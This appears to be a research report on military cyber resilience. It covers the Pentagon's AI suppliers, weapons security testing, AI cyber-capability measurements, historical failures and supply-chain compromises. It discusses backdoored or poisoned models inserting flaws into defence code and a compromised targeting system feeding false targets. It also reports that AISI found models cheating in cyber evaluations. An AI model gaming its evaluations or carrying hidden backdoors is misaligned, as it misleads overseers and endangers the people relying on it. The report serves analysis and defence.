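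At that rate, a target comes up for review about every 17 seconds, though many people share the task. An attacker who corrupted Maven could perhaps misdirect attacks from very different aircraft and missiles by giving their crews false targets, without writing a payload for any of them. People would still have to accept the suggestions, and they might notice a pattern of strange targets. Steckler describes most military AI as narrow tools that help people process data, and says that even drones with some autonomy need considerable involvement from a pilot. In late 2026, a compromised language model would therefore threaten decisions much more directly than it would the machinery of weapons.

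The Pentagon buys these models from very few companies. Albon (2025), in *Pentagon taps four commercial tech firms to expand military use of AI*, names the original group as Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI. By late 2026 Anthropic was out. The other three supply GenAI.mil, a platform for unclassified work:

| Supplier | Product | Known use by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Palantir | Maven Smart System | Targeting and intelligence on classified networks |
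| Google | Gemini | GenAI.mil |
| OpenAI | ChatGPT | GenAI.mil since August 2026; Maven |
| xAI | Grok | GenAI.mil since August 2026; Maven |
| Anthropic | Claude | Formerly Maven and other classified systems; excluded |

GenAI.mil had almost 1.7 million users by July (Kelley, 2026, *GenAI.mil records almost 1.7M users, plans new model additions*), before Grok and ChatGPT joined Gemini on the platform on 31 August (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal*). Three million people have access to the new models (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Pentagon gives 3 million workers access to special ChatGPT and Grok versions*). These figures describe the whole platform, so they do not show how many people choose each model.

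An AI platform can be widely used but have little access to other systems. One official complained in September that GenAI.mil could not connect to other programs or read an inbox, and did not let the official build agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own. Under those limits, a compromised model could read what people typed and mislead them, but it could do little by itself. The limits may not last, since the platform's staff had already begun in July to train sailors to build agents.

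### Replacing Claude

In 2026 the Pentagon had to remove one of these suppliers, Anthropic, from its systems. US defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude since 2024, and contractors had built it into their own products. Anthropic's terms prohibited the use of Claude for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth demanded that the company allow all lawful uses, and when it refused, he designated it a supply-chain risk. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), on 6 March the department's chief information officer ordered Anthropic's products removed within 180 days.

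That period ended on 2 September. About a week later, the Pentagon's technology chief, Emil Michael, said that roughly 90 percent of the classified work had moved to other models and that Maven had switched months earlier. He admitted that the Pentagon had been "solely reliant on one model" and called this a mistake regardless of the dispute (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). The Pentagon had stopped using Anthropic's tools by 5 October, according to *El Pentágono deja de utilizar las herramientas de IA de Anthropic* (2026), a BBC report in Prensa Libre. *美 국방부·앤트로픽 갈등⋯'클로드' 퇴출* (정, 2026) explains that the delay arose because Claude was in several systems.

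Replacing one supplier thus took about seven months, even with an order from the top and rival products on the market. That is fast compared with replacing a chip in a fleet of aircraft, but would be very slow if the supplier were sabotaging operations. Anthropic also cooperated by offering to help with the move, and the Pentagon required it to keep providing Claude for up to six months in the meantime. Palantir's technology chief said that the change had not disrupted operations (Belfiore, 2026, *Palantir affirme que le Pentagone n'utilise plus les modèles d'Anthropic*). Palantir sells the system and would be expected to say so, although Michael also reported that Maven's users preferred the newer ChatGPT.

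*Pentagon's ouster of Anthropic opens doors for small AI rivals* (Stone, 2026) reports that the Pentagon now has several models where it had one, and that the dispute led generals to call smaller AI companies. Having several models makes the withdrawal of any one supplier less damaging. It protects less against a backdoor if every unit can use every model, because an attacker may need to corrupt only one of them. Different models also tend to make the same mistakes, as the experiments on correlated errors found. Maven stayed in place while the models inside it changed, so the most widely shared part of the system still has a single supplier.

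Two courts have considered whether Anthropic was a threat. The government first argued that the company had backdoor access to Claude after delivery, but later abandoned most of this argument, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). The court found it undisputed that Anthropic had no such access. The company could not see how the military used the model and had no technical means of enforcing its restrictions. The government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. On 27 August the court ruled that the designation was unlawful and was retaliation for Anthropic's criticism.

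On 25 September an appeals court in Washington ruled the opposite way, two to one, in a separate case under a different law. The majority held that the Pentagon "reasonably feared" that Anthropic might change Claude's design so that it would refuse some national-security work (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). The two courts considered partly different dangers. A company with no way to reach a model it has delivered may still be able to alter the next version before delivery, which is where a supply-chain backdoor would enter. Neither court found that Anthropic had hidden anything in Claude, and the same worry applies to the companies that replaced Anthropic.

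The exclusion remained in force in early December 2026. Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case, and the case was still open in November, according to Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the court to grant the request because it has overturned similar panel decisions before. The Pentagon defended the ban in September amid disagreement within the government, according to Curi (2026) in *Top Pentagon official reaffirms Anthropic blacklist despite Lutnick comments*. Officials were still discussing work with Anthropic on its newer model, Mythos, according to the California ruling.

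Removing an AI model does not remove the code it has written. In the opinion piece *Your Defense Code Is Already AI-Generated. Now What?*, Sandelin (2026), a NATO agency employee, argues that nearly all AI coding tools depend on three or four underlying models. Sandelin cites an experiment in which researchers planted a backdoor in a model by corrupting 160 of its 80,000 training files, and warns that one poisoned model could put identical weaknesses into every defence system built with it. The weaknesses would probably not be identical, since Sandelin also notes that these tools write different code for different projects, and even for the same request on different occasions. An attacker might therefore have to find and exploit each weakness separately.

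Finished code does not show which model wrote it, and suppliers rarely keep records of this. The California court described contractors' products, some of which had been made with Claude's help but did not necessarily contain the model. An order to remove Claude could leave that code in place, and if the model had been corrupt, the Pentagon would have had no reliable list of what to check.

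## Security tests and the cost of attacking each additional platform

Diversity protects an arsenal only if each new platform takes the attacker a lot of new work (*v* in the earlier cost equation). Nobody has published a measurement of *v* for weapons. The closest evidence comes from Pentagon testers, who attack weapons to find weaknesses before an enemy does.

### Tests of American weapons, 2012 to 2017

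GAO's *Weapon Systems Cybersecurity* (2018) draws on test reports on selected weapons from 2012 to 2017 and interviews with nine programme offices. Most of the weapons were still in development, so their makers may have fixed some of the flaws before delivery. GAO does not name the weapons, and its definition of a weapon system includes radios and satellites.

Nearly all the major programmes that went through operational testing in those years had flaws that could endanger the mission. In one case, two testers got into a weapon within an hour and had full control of it within a day. That is very little effort by the standards of NSA's scale, where even the least demanding class of attack includes efforts of up to about six person-years. Another team took over the operators' terminals, and a different one displayed a message telling users to insert two quarters to continue. Some weapons did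 better, including one that kept out remote attackers, although not insiders or people who could physically get near it.

"Full control" probably means control of the weapon's computers. In GAO's examples, testers watched screens, disrupted equipment, and copied or deleted data, which is mostly access and denial. Making a weapon carry out an attacker's orders in combat could take much longer. Testers sometimes caused denial almost by accident. In some tests a basic scan shut down parts of the system, and one team had to stop for safety reasons after scanning. When another team rebooted a system to imitate an attack, the operators suspected nothing because it often crashed anyway.

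Known flaws could go unfixed for a long time. One team found that the programme had corrected only 1 of 20 flaws from an earlier assessment, and used the same flaws to take control again. Officials said they had a solution and blamed the contractor for not applying it. Another team used ten flaws that earlier testers had already reported. GAO gives no overall repair rate, so these two cases may be unusually bad. But where repairs are this slow, an attacker can work through several platforms in turn with little risk that the first exploit will stop working.

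### What carries over from one weapon to the next

Very different weapons had the same kinds of weakness. Poor password management was common, and several weapons contained commercial or open-source software that still had its default password. Some sent internal messages unencrypted. An attacker who has learned to look for these mistakes in one weapon can look for them in the next, so at least part of *v* should fall with practice.

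Weapons can share a type of mistake without sharing the same flaw. GAO warns that its examples are unique to each weapon, and a password from one won't work on another unless both have the same default. The testers' experience therefore suggests that skills carry over between weapons more easily than exploits do.

Secrecy may make weapons more alike by allowing the same flaws to recur. The Pentagon usually classifies flaws in weapons in service as top secret or higher, and officials who assess one programme's flaws may not be allowed to tell another programme about them. Experts told GAO that flawed designs can reappear in new weapons because the designers never learned of the problem. Classification hides a flaw from attackers, but it also makes an attacker who discovers the flaw independently more likely to find it in other weapons.

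Some evidence suggests that diversity does make attacks harder. Programme officials told GAO that protecting a weapon requires technical knowledge of the particular system, such as a radar or an aircraft, as well as general cybersecurity expertise. People with both are hard to hire. An attacker presumably needs much of the same expertise, and knowing about radars will not help much with a submarine's machinery.

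The tests cannot show how large the reusable part is. To measure it, the Pentagon could give one team several weapons in turn and record how long each took, then compare weapons that share components with weapons that do not. No public report describes such an experiment. The tests also differ from a real campaign in ways that push the results in both directions:

| Condition | In the tests GAO reviewed | For a real attacker | Effect on the tester's task |
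|---|---|---|---|
| Time | Usually days or weeks, in one case 41 hours | Months or years | Harder |
| Design information | The programme office often provided it | Has to find or steal it | Easier |
| Equipment | A real weapon or a laboratory version | May never get one | Easier |
| Off-limits networks | Some contractor and classified networks | None | Harder |
| Number of weapons | Usually one at a time | As many as the plan requires | Easier |

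Several programme officials dismissed the results because testers had more information and access than an enemy would. Test organisations and NSA replied that this help makes up for the limits on the testers' time and money, and lets them imitate a more advanced attacker. Giving testers this help seems a reasonable way to find flaws, but it makes the one-day figure a poor estimate of *v* because it spares them the work that diversity is supposed to add. One test official also told GAO that the time needed to break in was not a useful measure of security, since a determined adversary can spend months on an attack.

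The tests provide even less information about supply-chain backdoors. Counterfeit parts were outside their scope, and GAO did not look closely at microelectronics. The teams generally looked for the easiest way in, and a team that can log in with a default password does not need a corrupted chip.

### The Pentagon's test office in 2026

The Pentagon's test office, the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E), judged 6 of 12 systems survivable in the year to September 2025, compared with 40 of 132 (30 percent) over the previous nine years. DOT&E's *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026) attributes the failures primarily to cyber vulnerabilities. This is weak evidence of improvement, because if the true rate were still 30 percent, at least six of twelve systems would pass about one time in eight.

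DOT&E also found that red teams, the military specialists who play the attacker, were having more difficulty getting into networks and staying there. Better defences could explain this, but DOT&E also thinks the teams are short of resources. Some networks and sub-systems remained off-limits to cyber testing. Its recommendations include assessing relevant supply chains and the "software factories" where programmes build their code, which suggests that such assessments are not yet routine.

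In 2018, GAO found that tests concentrated on individual weapons and that the Pentagon had no established way to examine how an attack on one weapon could affect a whole mission. Officials were starting to examine this in large exercises for two mission areas. By 2025, DOT&E was running six longer campaigns in which red teams used their access to the networks of commands around the world to prepare attacks on other commands. These campaigns are the closest public evidence on simultaneous attacks, and they show that planners expect access gained in one place to help an attacker elsewhere. But they mainly concerned military networks and did not measure how much work it would take to capture several kinds of weapon at once.

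The same programme found that cloud services had concentrated the cyber risks of several missions on shared infrastructure. An attacker who got into such a service might disrupt many units without incurring *v* for each of their platforms.

Future tests may reveal less. Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026) reports a June GAO finding that staff cuts since May 2025 "constrain the depth and breadth of oversight" that DOT&E can provide. DOT&E had 173 programmes on its oversight list, according to Legis1. GAO was particularly concerned about those on a faster purchasing route that skips some of the usual steps.

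### How quickly AI models are improving at cyber tasks

AI could reduce *v* by doing the study and programming that each platform requires. The most systematic public measurements come from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. Its tasks include finding and exploiting flaws and reverse engineering, which means working out how a program functions without its original code. AISI estimates how long a human expert would need for each task, then calculates the length of task that a model can complete 80 percent of the time.

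In February 2026 AISI estimated that this length had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024, or grown almost sixfold a year. In November 2025 it had estimated a doubling time of eight months. Two newer models, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, then did substantially better than either trend predicted, according to AISI's May post *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* On every attempt, Mythos Preview completed all six of the longest tasks, which would take an expert between 8 and 12 hours, so the test had become too easy to show the model's limits. Both companies have since released stronger models.

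Other groups have found similar rates. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports that a study by the research firm Lyptus, which worked with ten security professionals, found a doubling time of 5.7 months since 2024. For software engineering, AISI calculates a doubling time of 4.2 months from data by the research group METR.

AISI also tests whether models can carry out multi-step attacks on simulated networks. Mythos Preview completed a 32-step attack on a corporate network in 6 of 10 attempts, and an attack on an industrial control system in 3 of 10. The second result is more relevant to weapons because industrial controllers, like weapons, connect software to machinery. An earlier AISI paper, *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, found that models got further when they had more computing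 power, with no sign of a plateau. The gains were logarithmic, so each equal gain required multiplying the computing power. An attacker with a large budget could therefore pay for some additional capability, but each further gain would cost more.

These simulated networks are small and have no active defenders. The model starts with access to them and faces no penalty for setting off an alarm. AISI also found cheating in all of its cyber evaluations, which is another reason to be careful with individual success rates. The results are good evidence that models can do long sequences of technical work, but they don't show how often the same models would succeed against a defended military network.

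RAND's *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* found much less effect when it compared human attackers with and without AI tools. Half of the participants had the tools, which in general made no statistically significant difference to whether people completed any of three full attack chains. The findings are compatible because RAND tested how much models from 2025, such as OpenAI's GPT-5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1, helped people, while AISI tested what newer models could do alone.

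The ability to do this work more cheaply will probably spread beyond the companies that build the best models. AISI reported in July 2026 that the leading models anyone can download were four to seven months behind the best closed ones on cyber tasks, compared with six to ten months in its 2025 tests. It cautioned that downloadable models might not match the latest gains as quickly.

Few of these measurements include a price. *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude*, which Anthropic published in July 2026, does. It reports that the model Mythos Preview, working with one researcher, found an attack that effectively halved the key strength of HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme that had survived two years of expert review. The work took 60 hours and cost about $100,000 in model usage. That is less than half a year's pay for one of the most capable security specialists, who earn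 more than $200,000 a year according to GAO's 2018 review. However, HAWK's full design was public, unlike that of a missile's guidance software.

### More recorded flaws

Clubic's *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* reported in November 2026 that more than 100,000 software flaws had been publicly recorded that year by the middle of the month, more than twice the total for 2025. The security firm VulnCheck attributes most of the increase to AI, and found that the share of flaws that attackers exploit had stayed near 1.4 percent.

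Because the total has doubled, a steady share of 1.4 percent means twice as many exploited flaws, around 1,400 instead of fewer than 700. This mainly suggests that exploitation has kept pace with discovery, although attackers still ignore almost everything that people and models find. They may also start exploiting some of this year's flaws later.

The increase has more to do with how an attacker could get into an arsenal's weapons than with what the attacker could do once inside. Weapons contain commercial and open-source software, so they probably have some of the new flaws, which an attacker could use instead of planting a backdoor. The public records do not cover most software written for a single weapon, and an attacker who found a flaw in that software would learn little from it about how to steer the weapon.

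### A large program translated in eleven days

Writing a payload for a second platform partly involves adapting code that already works on the first. The best recent evidence of how much work it takes to adapt code comes from a civilian project. Sumner (2026), in *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, describes how one engineer, supervising Anthropic's Claude, translated about 535,000 lines of Bun, a tool for running web software, from one programming language to another in 11 days. freek.dev's *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, a short summary, says the alternative was to pause work on new features for a year. Anthropic owns Bun and employs Sumner, so it had an interest in a good result, but the program is public and others can examine it.

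Applying this to weapons is an inference. If an attacker had a working payload for one aircraft and the full software of a similar one, a model might do most of the work of adapting the payload in days or weeks. Differences in programming language, processor or software layout, which are some of the most common differences between platforms, would then give much less protection than they have so far.

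Bun was unusually well suited to this kind of work, however. Its developers had all the original code, the new version had to do exactly what the old one did, and the model could use a large set of automatic tests to find out within minutes whether a change had broken anything. Someone attacking a secret weapon would usually have no such tests and perhaps only part of the code. The task would also be different, because a payload for a missile has to produce different effects from one for a ship. The result therefore applies best to two related platforms whose software the attacker has already stolen.

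### Secret designs, scarce hardware and isolated networks

An AI model cannot work out by reasoning alone which message in a particular aircraft moves the rudder. Someone has to obtain the design documents, the software or the equipment. The National Academies made this point about fighter avionics in 2009, and it still holds. Espionage can provide the information, and AI may make espionage easier when the documents are on a contractor's ordinary office network. A large theft could cover several platforms if one contractor designed them all.

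The attacker then has to test the payload. Stuxnet, the program that sabotaged Iranian centrifuges, is the usual example of how closely such an attack has to fit its target. An AI model could write a simulator of a flight computer, but the simulator would be wrong wherever the attacker's information was wrong. Real test equipment is scarce, expensive and hard to buy discreetly. A state that has captured an enemy missile, or bought the same export model, would have a large advantage here over a criminal group or an AI system acting without human help.

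Suppose that, in the earlier toy example, four of the five person-years for each payload are spent on study and programming, and one on obtaining equipment and testing. If AI reduces the study and programming tenfold, each payload takes 1.4 person-years, and an attack on twenty platforms with a shared foothold takes 78 instead of 150. If the study and programming took no time, the total would still be 70. The tenfold reduction therefore achieves most of the possible saving, and most of the remaining work is on the foothold and the hardware. The split between the two parts is invented, and a platform whose software runs on a cheap commercial board could require almost no hardware work.

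A weapon with no direct internet connection can still be attacked through other openings, including radio and radar receivers. GAO made this point in response to several programme officials who said their weapons were safer than other systems because they lacked such a connection. In fiscal year 2023, DOT&E found that relatively simple cyberattacks by radio had "caused critical mission disruptions". Disrupting a weapon only denies its use, though, and sending it detailed instructions over an encrypted link would be much harder. A supply-chain backdoor starts inside the weapon, so isolation is more useful for stopping the attacker from directing it afterwards than for keeping it out. An attacker may therefore still find it difficult to coordinate twenty platforms with different radios and encryption, even when a model can write all twenty payloads.

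### What defenders gain

Defenders can use the same models, and they often have what an attacker lacks, such as the original code, the real hardware and people who know how the weapon should behave. AISI's *Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI* (2026) describes a two-week exercise in which the institute's staff used frontier models to look for weaknesses in their own research platform. DOT&E plans to give its red teams AI-enhanced tools. If a model can reduce the work of attacking each additional platform, it should also reduce the work of inspecting it, and the defender can start before the weapon enters service.

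The defender does not always have full access. One military test agency could not fully assess a weapon because the contractor owned parts of its networks and data. In a varied arsenal, many companies may each hold such rights over a different piece.

Repairing flaws was also a bigger problem than finding them in the programme that had repaired 1 of 20. Some deployed weapons can receive new software only when they return to particular locations, and each platform needs its own tests before anyone can trust the change. As Cowan argued, diversity makes more work for the defender too, who has to repair every platform even if an attacker chooses only a few. A backdoor in a chip's circuits would be harder still to repair, because a software update might block some uses of it but could not remove it.

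## Accidental failures that struck many military systems at once

Security testers usually attack one weapon at a time, so their tests provide little evidence about whether many different weapons could fail together. Accidents provide some, because a faulty update sometimes reaches thousands of machines of different kinds on the same day. When some of the machines keep working, investigators can often find out why.

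### The GPS update of January 2010

On 11 January 2010, the US Air Force installed new software in the ground stations that control the GPS satellites, and some military receivers soon had trouble locking on to the signal. Civilian receivers, which use different signals, had no problems. *Glitch Shows How Much Military Relies on GPS*, an Associated Press report published by CBS News, gives the official estimate that the update could have affected 8,000 to 10,000 of the more than 800,000 receivers in military use, or about 1 percent. The receivers in that 1 percent all came from one manufacturer, a division of Trimble Navigation.

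GPS World's *New Kid on the Block* explains why other makers' receivers kept working. Many military receivers contain a security module called SAASM, which can check that a message really comes from GPS. The receivers had had this function for some time, but the ground stations only began sending the code for it with the update. Most receivers processed the code correctly, but a software error kept one manufacturer's receivers from authenticating the message.

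This failure is close to a direct test of whether diversity protects against denial. The satellites broadcast to receivers everywhere, including those in weapons with no network connection, and roughly 99 percent of the receivers kept working because manufacturers' software differed. If Trimble had supplied all of them, the US military could have lost GPS almost everywhere at once.

Diversity also made the error harder to catch. The Air Force had tested the update on some types of receiver, but its testers had no sample of the affected type, according to *Air Force* (2010), another Associated Press report. Trimble had run its own tests and found nothing wrong. DOT&E's *NAVSTAR GPS* describes many versions of receiver on many platforms, and reports that the Air Force had not satisfactorily addressed an earlier recommendation to test both new and old ones. The Air Force acquired a large collection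 of receivers for testing only after the failure. As in the toy example of five designs, diversity made it more likely that some receivers would fail but much less likely that all of them would.

The Air Force first blamed defective software in the receivers, then called it a compatibility problem. By September, the GPS Wing's *GPSW Panel Session* (2010) attributed the failure to receivers that did not comply with the specification. The GPS Wing had helped introduce the update and so had an interest in that conclusion, but GPS World also thought strict compliance might have prevented the failure.

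### Repairs and effects on weapons

The Air Force took less than two weeks to identify the cause and begin installing a temporary fix. It could not go back to the old software because the next generation of satellites needed the new version and the first launch was months away, so it had to find and repair the receivers. SpaceNews reports that a crisis team contacted users around the world, including in Iraq and Afghanistan. Some users did not know whether they had an affected receiver, because their receiver was inside another box or in a place they could not reach. By early May, Trimble had finished a permanent fix for one of the two affected models and was close to finishing the fix for the other. Both fixes still had to pass a security certification.

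The only confirmed interruption was to the Navy's X-47B, an experimental drone. An Air Force contract notice put the cost at almost $1 million a day while the aircraft was grounded, but the Navy said the programme had not been delayed. A fix arrived within a month.

Accounts conflict on how the failure affected weapons already in service. According to the notice, the armed forces had temporarily stopped using certain weapons, including the Army's Excalibur guided artillery shell. HeraldNet's *GPS glitch hit some military systems in January* reports that the Air Force later told the Associated Press that Excalibur had a different problem. The Air Force also said that the failure had not disabled any weapon system in use, according to Elliott (2010), in *GPS glitch hits weapons*. The notice was meant to justify a $900,000 contract without competition, so its writers had a reason to stress the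 urgency, and the Air Force had reason to reassure the public when it made its later statements. The correction about Excalibur is specific enough to be credible, but the broader denial is hard to check because the Air Force refused to list the affected systems.

The effect may have been small partly because equipment does not always need GPS. The Air Force said some applications that used the faulty receivers had no problems when they lost the signal. Many aircraft and missiles can also navigate by measuring their own movement, at least for a while.

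### Did 86 weapon systems have the faulty receiver?

SpaceNews also reported that the type of receiver with the problem was in "at least 86" US weapon systems. The number probably refers to SAASM receivers in general, because SpaceNews describes SAASM itself as the affected type, although only two Trimble models had the fault. CBS News reports that 100 or more US defence systems relied on GPS, so a count of 86 would be natural for SAASM, the standard military security module, but surprising for two models that made up about 1 percent of receivers.

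It would still be possible, though. SMC Public Affairs' *10,000th GPS Embeddable Receiver delivered to joint warfighters* describes a receiver from another manufacturer, Rockwell Collins, that was in more than 50 types of ground platform, from the Army's main battle tank to a hand-held computer for aiming mortars. The Army had received 10,000 of them, an average of fewer than 200 for each type. A fault in this one model could therefore have affected dozens of types of platform but only about 1 percent of the military's receivers.

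The number of platforms affected can thus be a poor measure of how much an armed force has lost. Suppose 50 platforms have 1,000 units each, and 1,000 faulty parts each disable one unit. If the parts are spread evenly, all 50 platforms are affected, but each loses only 2 percent of its units. If the parts are all in one platform, that platform is lost completely and the other 49 are unaffected. The X-47B was an extreme case of such concentration, since the programme had only two aircraft and a handful of faulty receivers could stop it.

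### The GPS update of September 2017

Another change to the GPS ground software caused trouble in 2017. Each satellite's message includes a number that identifies the current set of clock data. The specification allowed values from 0 to 1023, but the U.S. Air Force had typically used only 0 to 255. *Air Force Memo on GPS Control Segment Software Change* (2017) describes how, on 21 September, a squadron installed software that used the full range. By 29 September, problems had been reported in several thousand receivers, whose makers had not properly followed the specification.

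This was mainly a civilian failure. Most of the receivers were in emergency-response systems in Japan and Korea, according to RNT Foundation's *Thousands Fail After Air Force GPS Change* (2017), and the memo does not mention any weapon. The failure is still relevant because manufacturers who have never dealt with each other could easily make the same mistake, as separate programmers did in Knight and Leveson's experiment. Receivers designed for the signal as it is, and not for everything the specification allows, can work perfectly for years until the signal changes. Neither account gives the number of manufacturers involved.

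This time the Air Force removed the update, which let it address the shared cause without first finding and repairing thousands of receivers. But removing the update led to a long delay. The Air Force initially planned to reinstall the change in March 2018 at the earliest, but in February 2019 the squadron was preparing to do so that summer, according to The American Surveyor's *CGSIC* (2019).

### Conficker in British and French forces

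Most accidents that hit many military computers at once have affected office networks rather than weapons. Conficker, a self-spreading program that infected millions of Windows computers from late 2008, got into British and French military networks in January 2009. Somebody wrote it deliberately, but there is no sign that they were targeting armed forces. It used a flaw that Microsoft had fixed in October 2008, so it mostly reached organisations that had been slow to update. It could also spread on USB sticks.

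In Britain, Conficker infected office computers across the Ministry of Defence, including those that Royal Navy ships used for email and administration. Some networks still had problems two weeks later. The ministry said the infection had not reached weapons or navigation. The command systems of British nuclear submarines also ran on Windows, so their separation from the office network probably protected them, rather than an unusual operating system.

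In France, Conficker infected Intramar, the navy's ordinary internal network, which the navy cut off from other military networks. The newspaper Libération reported that naval Rafale fighters could not take off on 15 and 16 January because they could not download their flight plans, and that the navy then found another way to load them. Nobody reported Conficker in the aircraft themselves. If the report is right, an infection of office computers briefly grounded fighters that ran entirely different software.

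### The CrowdStrike failure of July 2024

CrowdStrike sells Falcon, a security program that runs deep inside a computer's operating system and watches for intruders. On 19 July 2024, the company sent out a faulty update that crashed Windows computers and often left them unable to restart. Doan and Day (2024), in *The worst IT catastrophe ever hit less than 1% of all Microsoft*, report that the update affected 8.5 million devices. CrowdStrike withdrew it after 78 minutes, but technicians had to repair many machines by hand, which took days.

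That small share of machines caused a great deal of disruption because Falcon's main users were large organisations. Airlines cancelled about 5,000 flights that day, although their aircraft, like the Rafales, still worked. Delta Air Lines cancelled more than 7,000 over five days, partly because its crew-tracking program could not catch up with the changes.

Apple and Linux computers kept working because the faulty file was only for Windows. This is good evidence that a mixture of operating systems can limit a single failure, but weaker evidence that it would limit an attack through a shared supplier. CrowdStrike's software had caused similar crashes on Linux machines that April, so an attacker who controlled the company's updates might have been able to stop Windows and Linux computers on the same day.

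The documented effects on armed forces are slight. General C.Q. Brown, the chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff, said the same day that he had received no reports of any impact on military operations. Breaking Defense's *Joint Chiefs Chairman says DoD operations not affected by widespread CrowdStrike ‘glitch’* (2024) notes that CrowdStrike nevertheless had Pentagon business and had advertised that it protected some of the department's most critical assets. DefenseScoop's *DOD ‘monitoring’ networks in wake of CrowdStrike outage* adds some detail:

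- The Navy, the Marine Corps and US Transportation Command reported no interruptions.
- The Defense Health Agency did not use the affected software.
- The Army and the Air Force had not yet replied.

The Pentagon also declined to discuss the status of its networks, so minor failures could have gone unreported. The effect may have been small because parts of the department use Microsoft's own security product, Defender. If so, the different security software would have limited the failures, since these offices also run Windows.

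Diversity between countries had a clearer effect. Russia and Iran, which sanctions had largely cut off from American technology companies, reported no disruption, and daily services in China continued normally. In a war, a failure that hit only one side could matter much more than a larger one that hit both.

### A Dutch military network in August 2024

Five weeks later, a software error brought down NAFIN, the network that connects the Dutch armed forces. The Dutch Ministry of Defence's letter to parliament, *Brief van de Minister van Defensie* (2024), traces the failure to a fault in time synchronisation that stopped users from connecting. The ministry had no indication of an attack.

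The Dutch Ministry of Defence's follow-up letter, *Brief van de Staatssecretaris van Defensie* (2025), lists disruption to the military police, the coast guard, Eindhoven Airport, emergency control rooms and the armed forces' own office network. Ministries in The Hague also lost services. These users had little else in common, but variety in their equipment could not help because they all depended on the same network. The repair took 13 hours, more than three times the agreed target of four.

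Many processes continued normally during the failure, and border police found other ways to do their work. Neither letter mentions a disabled weapon, although the ministry withheld details of its classified systems. Afterwards, the ministry turned to older technology for some of its remedies: more computers and printers that do not need the internet, and instructions on paper.

### What limited the damage

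| Failure | Platform types reached | Units reached | Military effect | Recovery | Main limit on the damage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPS, 2010 | X-47B confirmed; total undisclosed | About 1 percent of military receivers | One development programme interrupted | Under two weeks to find the cause, months for permanent fixes | Other receivers had different software |
| GPS, 2017 | Mostly civilian emergency systems | Several thousand receivers | None reported | Problems reported within eight days; removal date not given | The Air Force removed the update |
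| Conficker, 2009 | Office computers on land and on ships | No reliable military count | Lost email; French fighters reportedly grounded | Two days for the fighters, over two weeks for some British networks | Weapons were on separate networks |
| CrowdStrike, 2024 | No weapon reported | 8.5 million Windows computers worldwide | None reported in US forces | 78 minutes to withdraw the update, days for repairs | Other operating systems and security products |
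| NAFIN, 2024 | Office and communications systems | Undisclosed | Lost connections, email and telephones | 13 hours | Some work did not need the network |

The 2010 case is the only one in which differences in design clearly protected military equipment. In the other cases, separate networks, a quick withdrawal or a manual alternative helped at least as much as differences in design, and a force with identical weapons could have all three. The cases do support the view that a shared service is a more dangerous chokepoint than a shared part, because everything that depends on the service can stop at the same time.

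### How a deliberate attack would differ

Accidents may understate what an attacker could do, because an attacker can choose the moment. Taking two weeks to diagnose a fault was tolerable in January 2010, when the most visible loss was an unfinished drone, but it could be far too long at the start of a war. The Dutch failure began in the evening, and outside evaluators found that the timing contributed to a long delay before senior officials heard about it. An attacker could also trigger several failures together, or start a new one as soon as the defender repaired the last.

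Repairs might also take longer after an attack. Trimble helped the Air Force find the faulty receivers and wrote the new software for them, and CrowdStrike withdrew its own update. If the supplier were corrupt, or an intruder controlled its systems, the defender could not trust the repair. The defender might not even realise at first that it had been attacked. The Dutch evaluators found that the ministry treated technical faults and cyberattacks as separate kinds of incident, and that the rush to restore the network made it harder to investigate whether an attacker was responsible.

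In other ways accidents overstate the danger. The Air Force and CrowdStrike had authority to send their updates and did so openly, through channels that the receiving machines trusted. An attacker would have to get into such a channel, or get a hidden function past a manufacturer's checks, and then avoid detection until the right moment. The known accidents are also an unrepresentative sample, because people write about the few updates that cause serious trouble and ignore the far larger number that cause none, although armed forces presumably keep some failures secret.

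An accident most resembles capture when a weapon works properly but acts on false information. CBS News reported that in 2001 a GPS-guided bomb from a US Navy F-18 landed in a residential part of Kabul, a mile from its target, because someone had entered the wrong coordinates. An attacker would need access to the planning systems for many weapons, or to a shared one such as Maven, to do the same deliberately across an arsenal.

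## Deliberate compromises of shared suppliers and equipment

An attacker can choose which compromised machines to use and what to make them do, whereas an accident with the same reach affects whatever depends on the faulty part. The attackers in the five cases below had, or reportedly had, a way into equipment in many places at once. Only Crypto AG and SolarWinds certainly involved a supply-chain backdoor. Stuxnet mostly used accidental flaws in Windows, the attackers in the Viasat case broke into a network, and nobody has independently verified what happened at Isfahan. These three cases are still relevant because an attacker who gets in by another route must also turn that access into a useful effect.

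### Crypto AG's cipher machines

Crypto AG, a Swiss company, made machines that governments used to encrypt the messages of their diplomats, soldiers and spies. In 1970 the CIA and its West German counterpart, the BND, secretly bought the company for about $5.75 million. The Washington Post and the German broadcaster ZDF revealed the purchase in 2020, drawing on internal CIA and BND histories. The Daily Herald reprinted the Post's account as *For decades, CIA read encrypted communications of allies and adversaries*. The US had influenced the company even before the purchase. From 1951 its founder, Boris Hagelin, sold his best machines only to countries Washington had approved, and in 1967 the company released an electronic model whose inner workings the NSA had designed.

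The rigged machines seemed to produce an endless stream of random characters, but the pattern repeated soon enough for NSA's computers to find it. This sometimes cut codebreaking from months to seconds. NSA did not program the machines to reveal their keys, and it still had to intercept each message.

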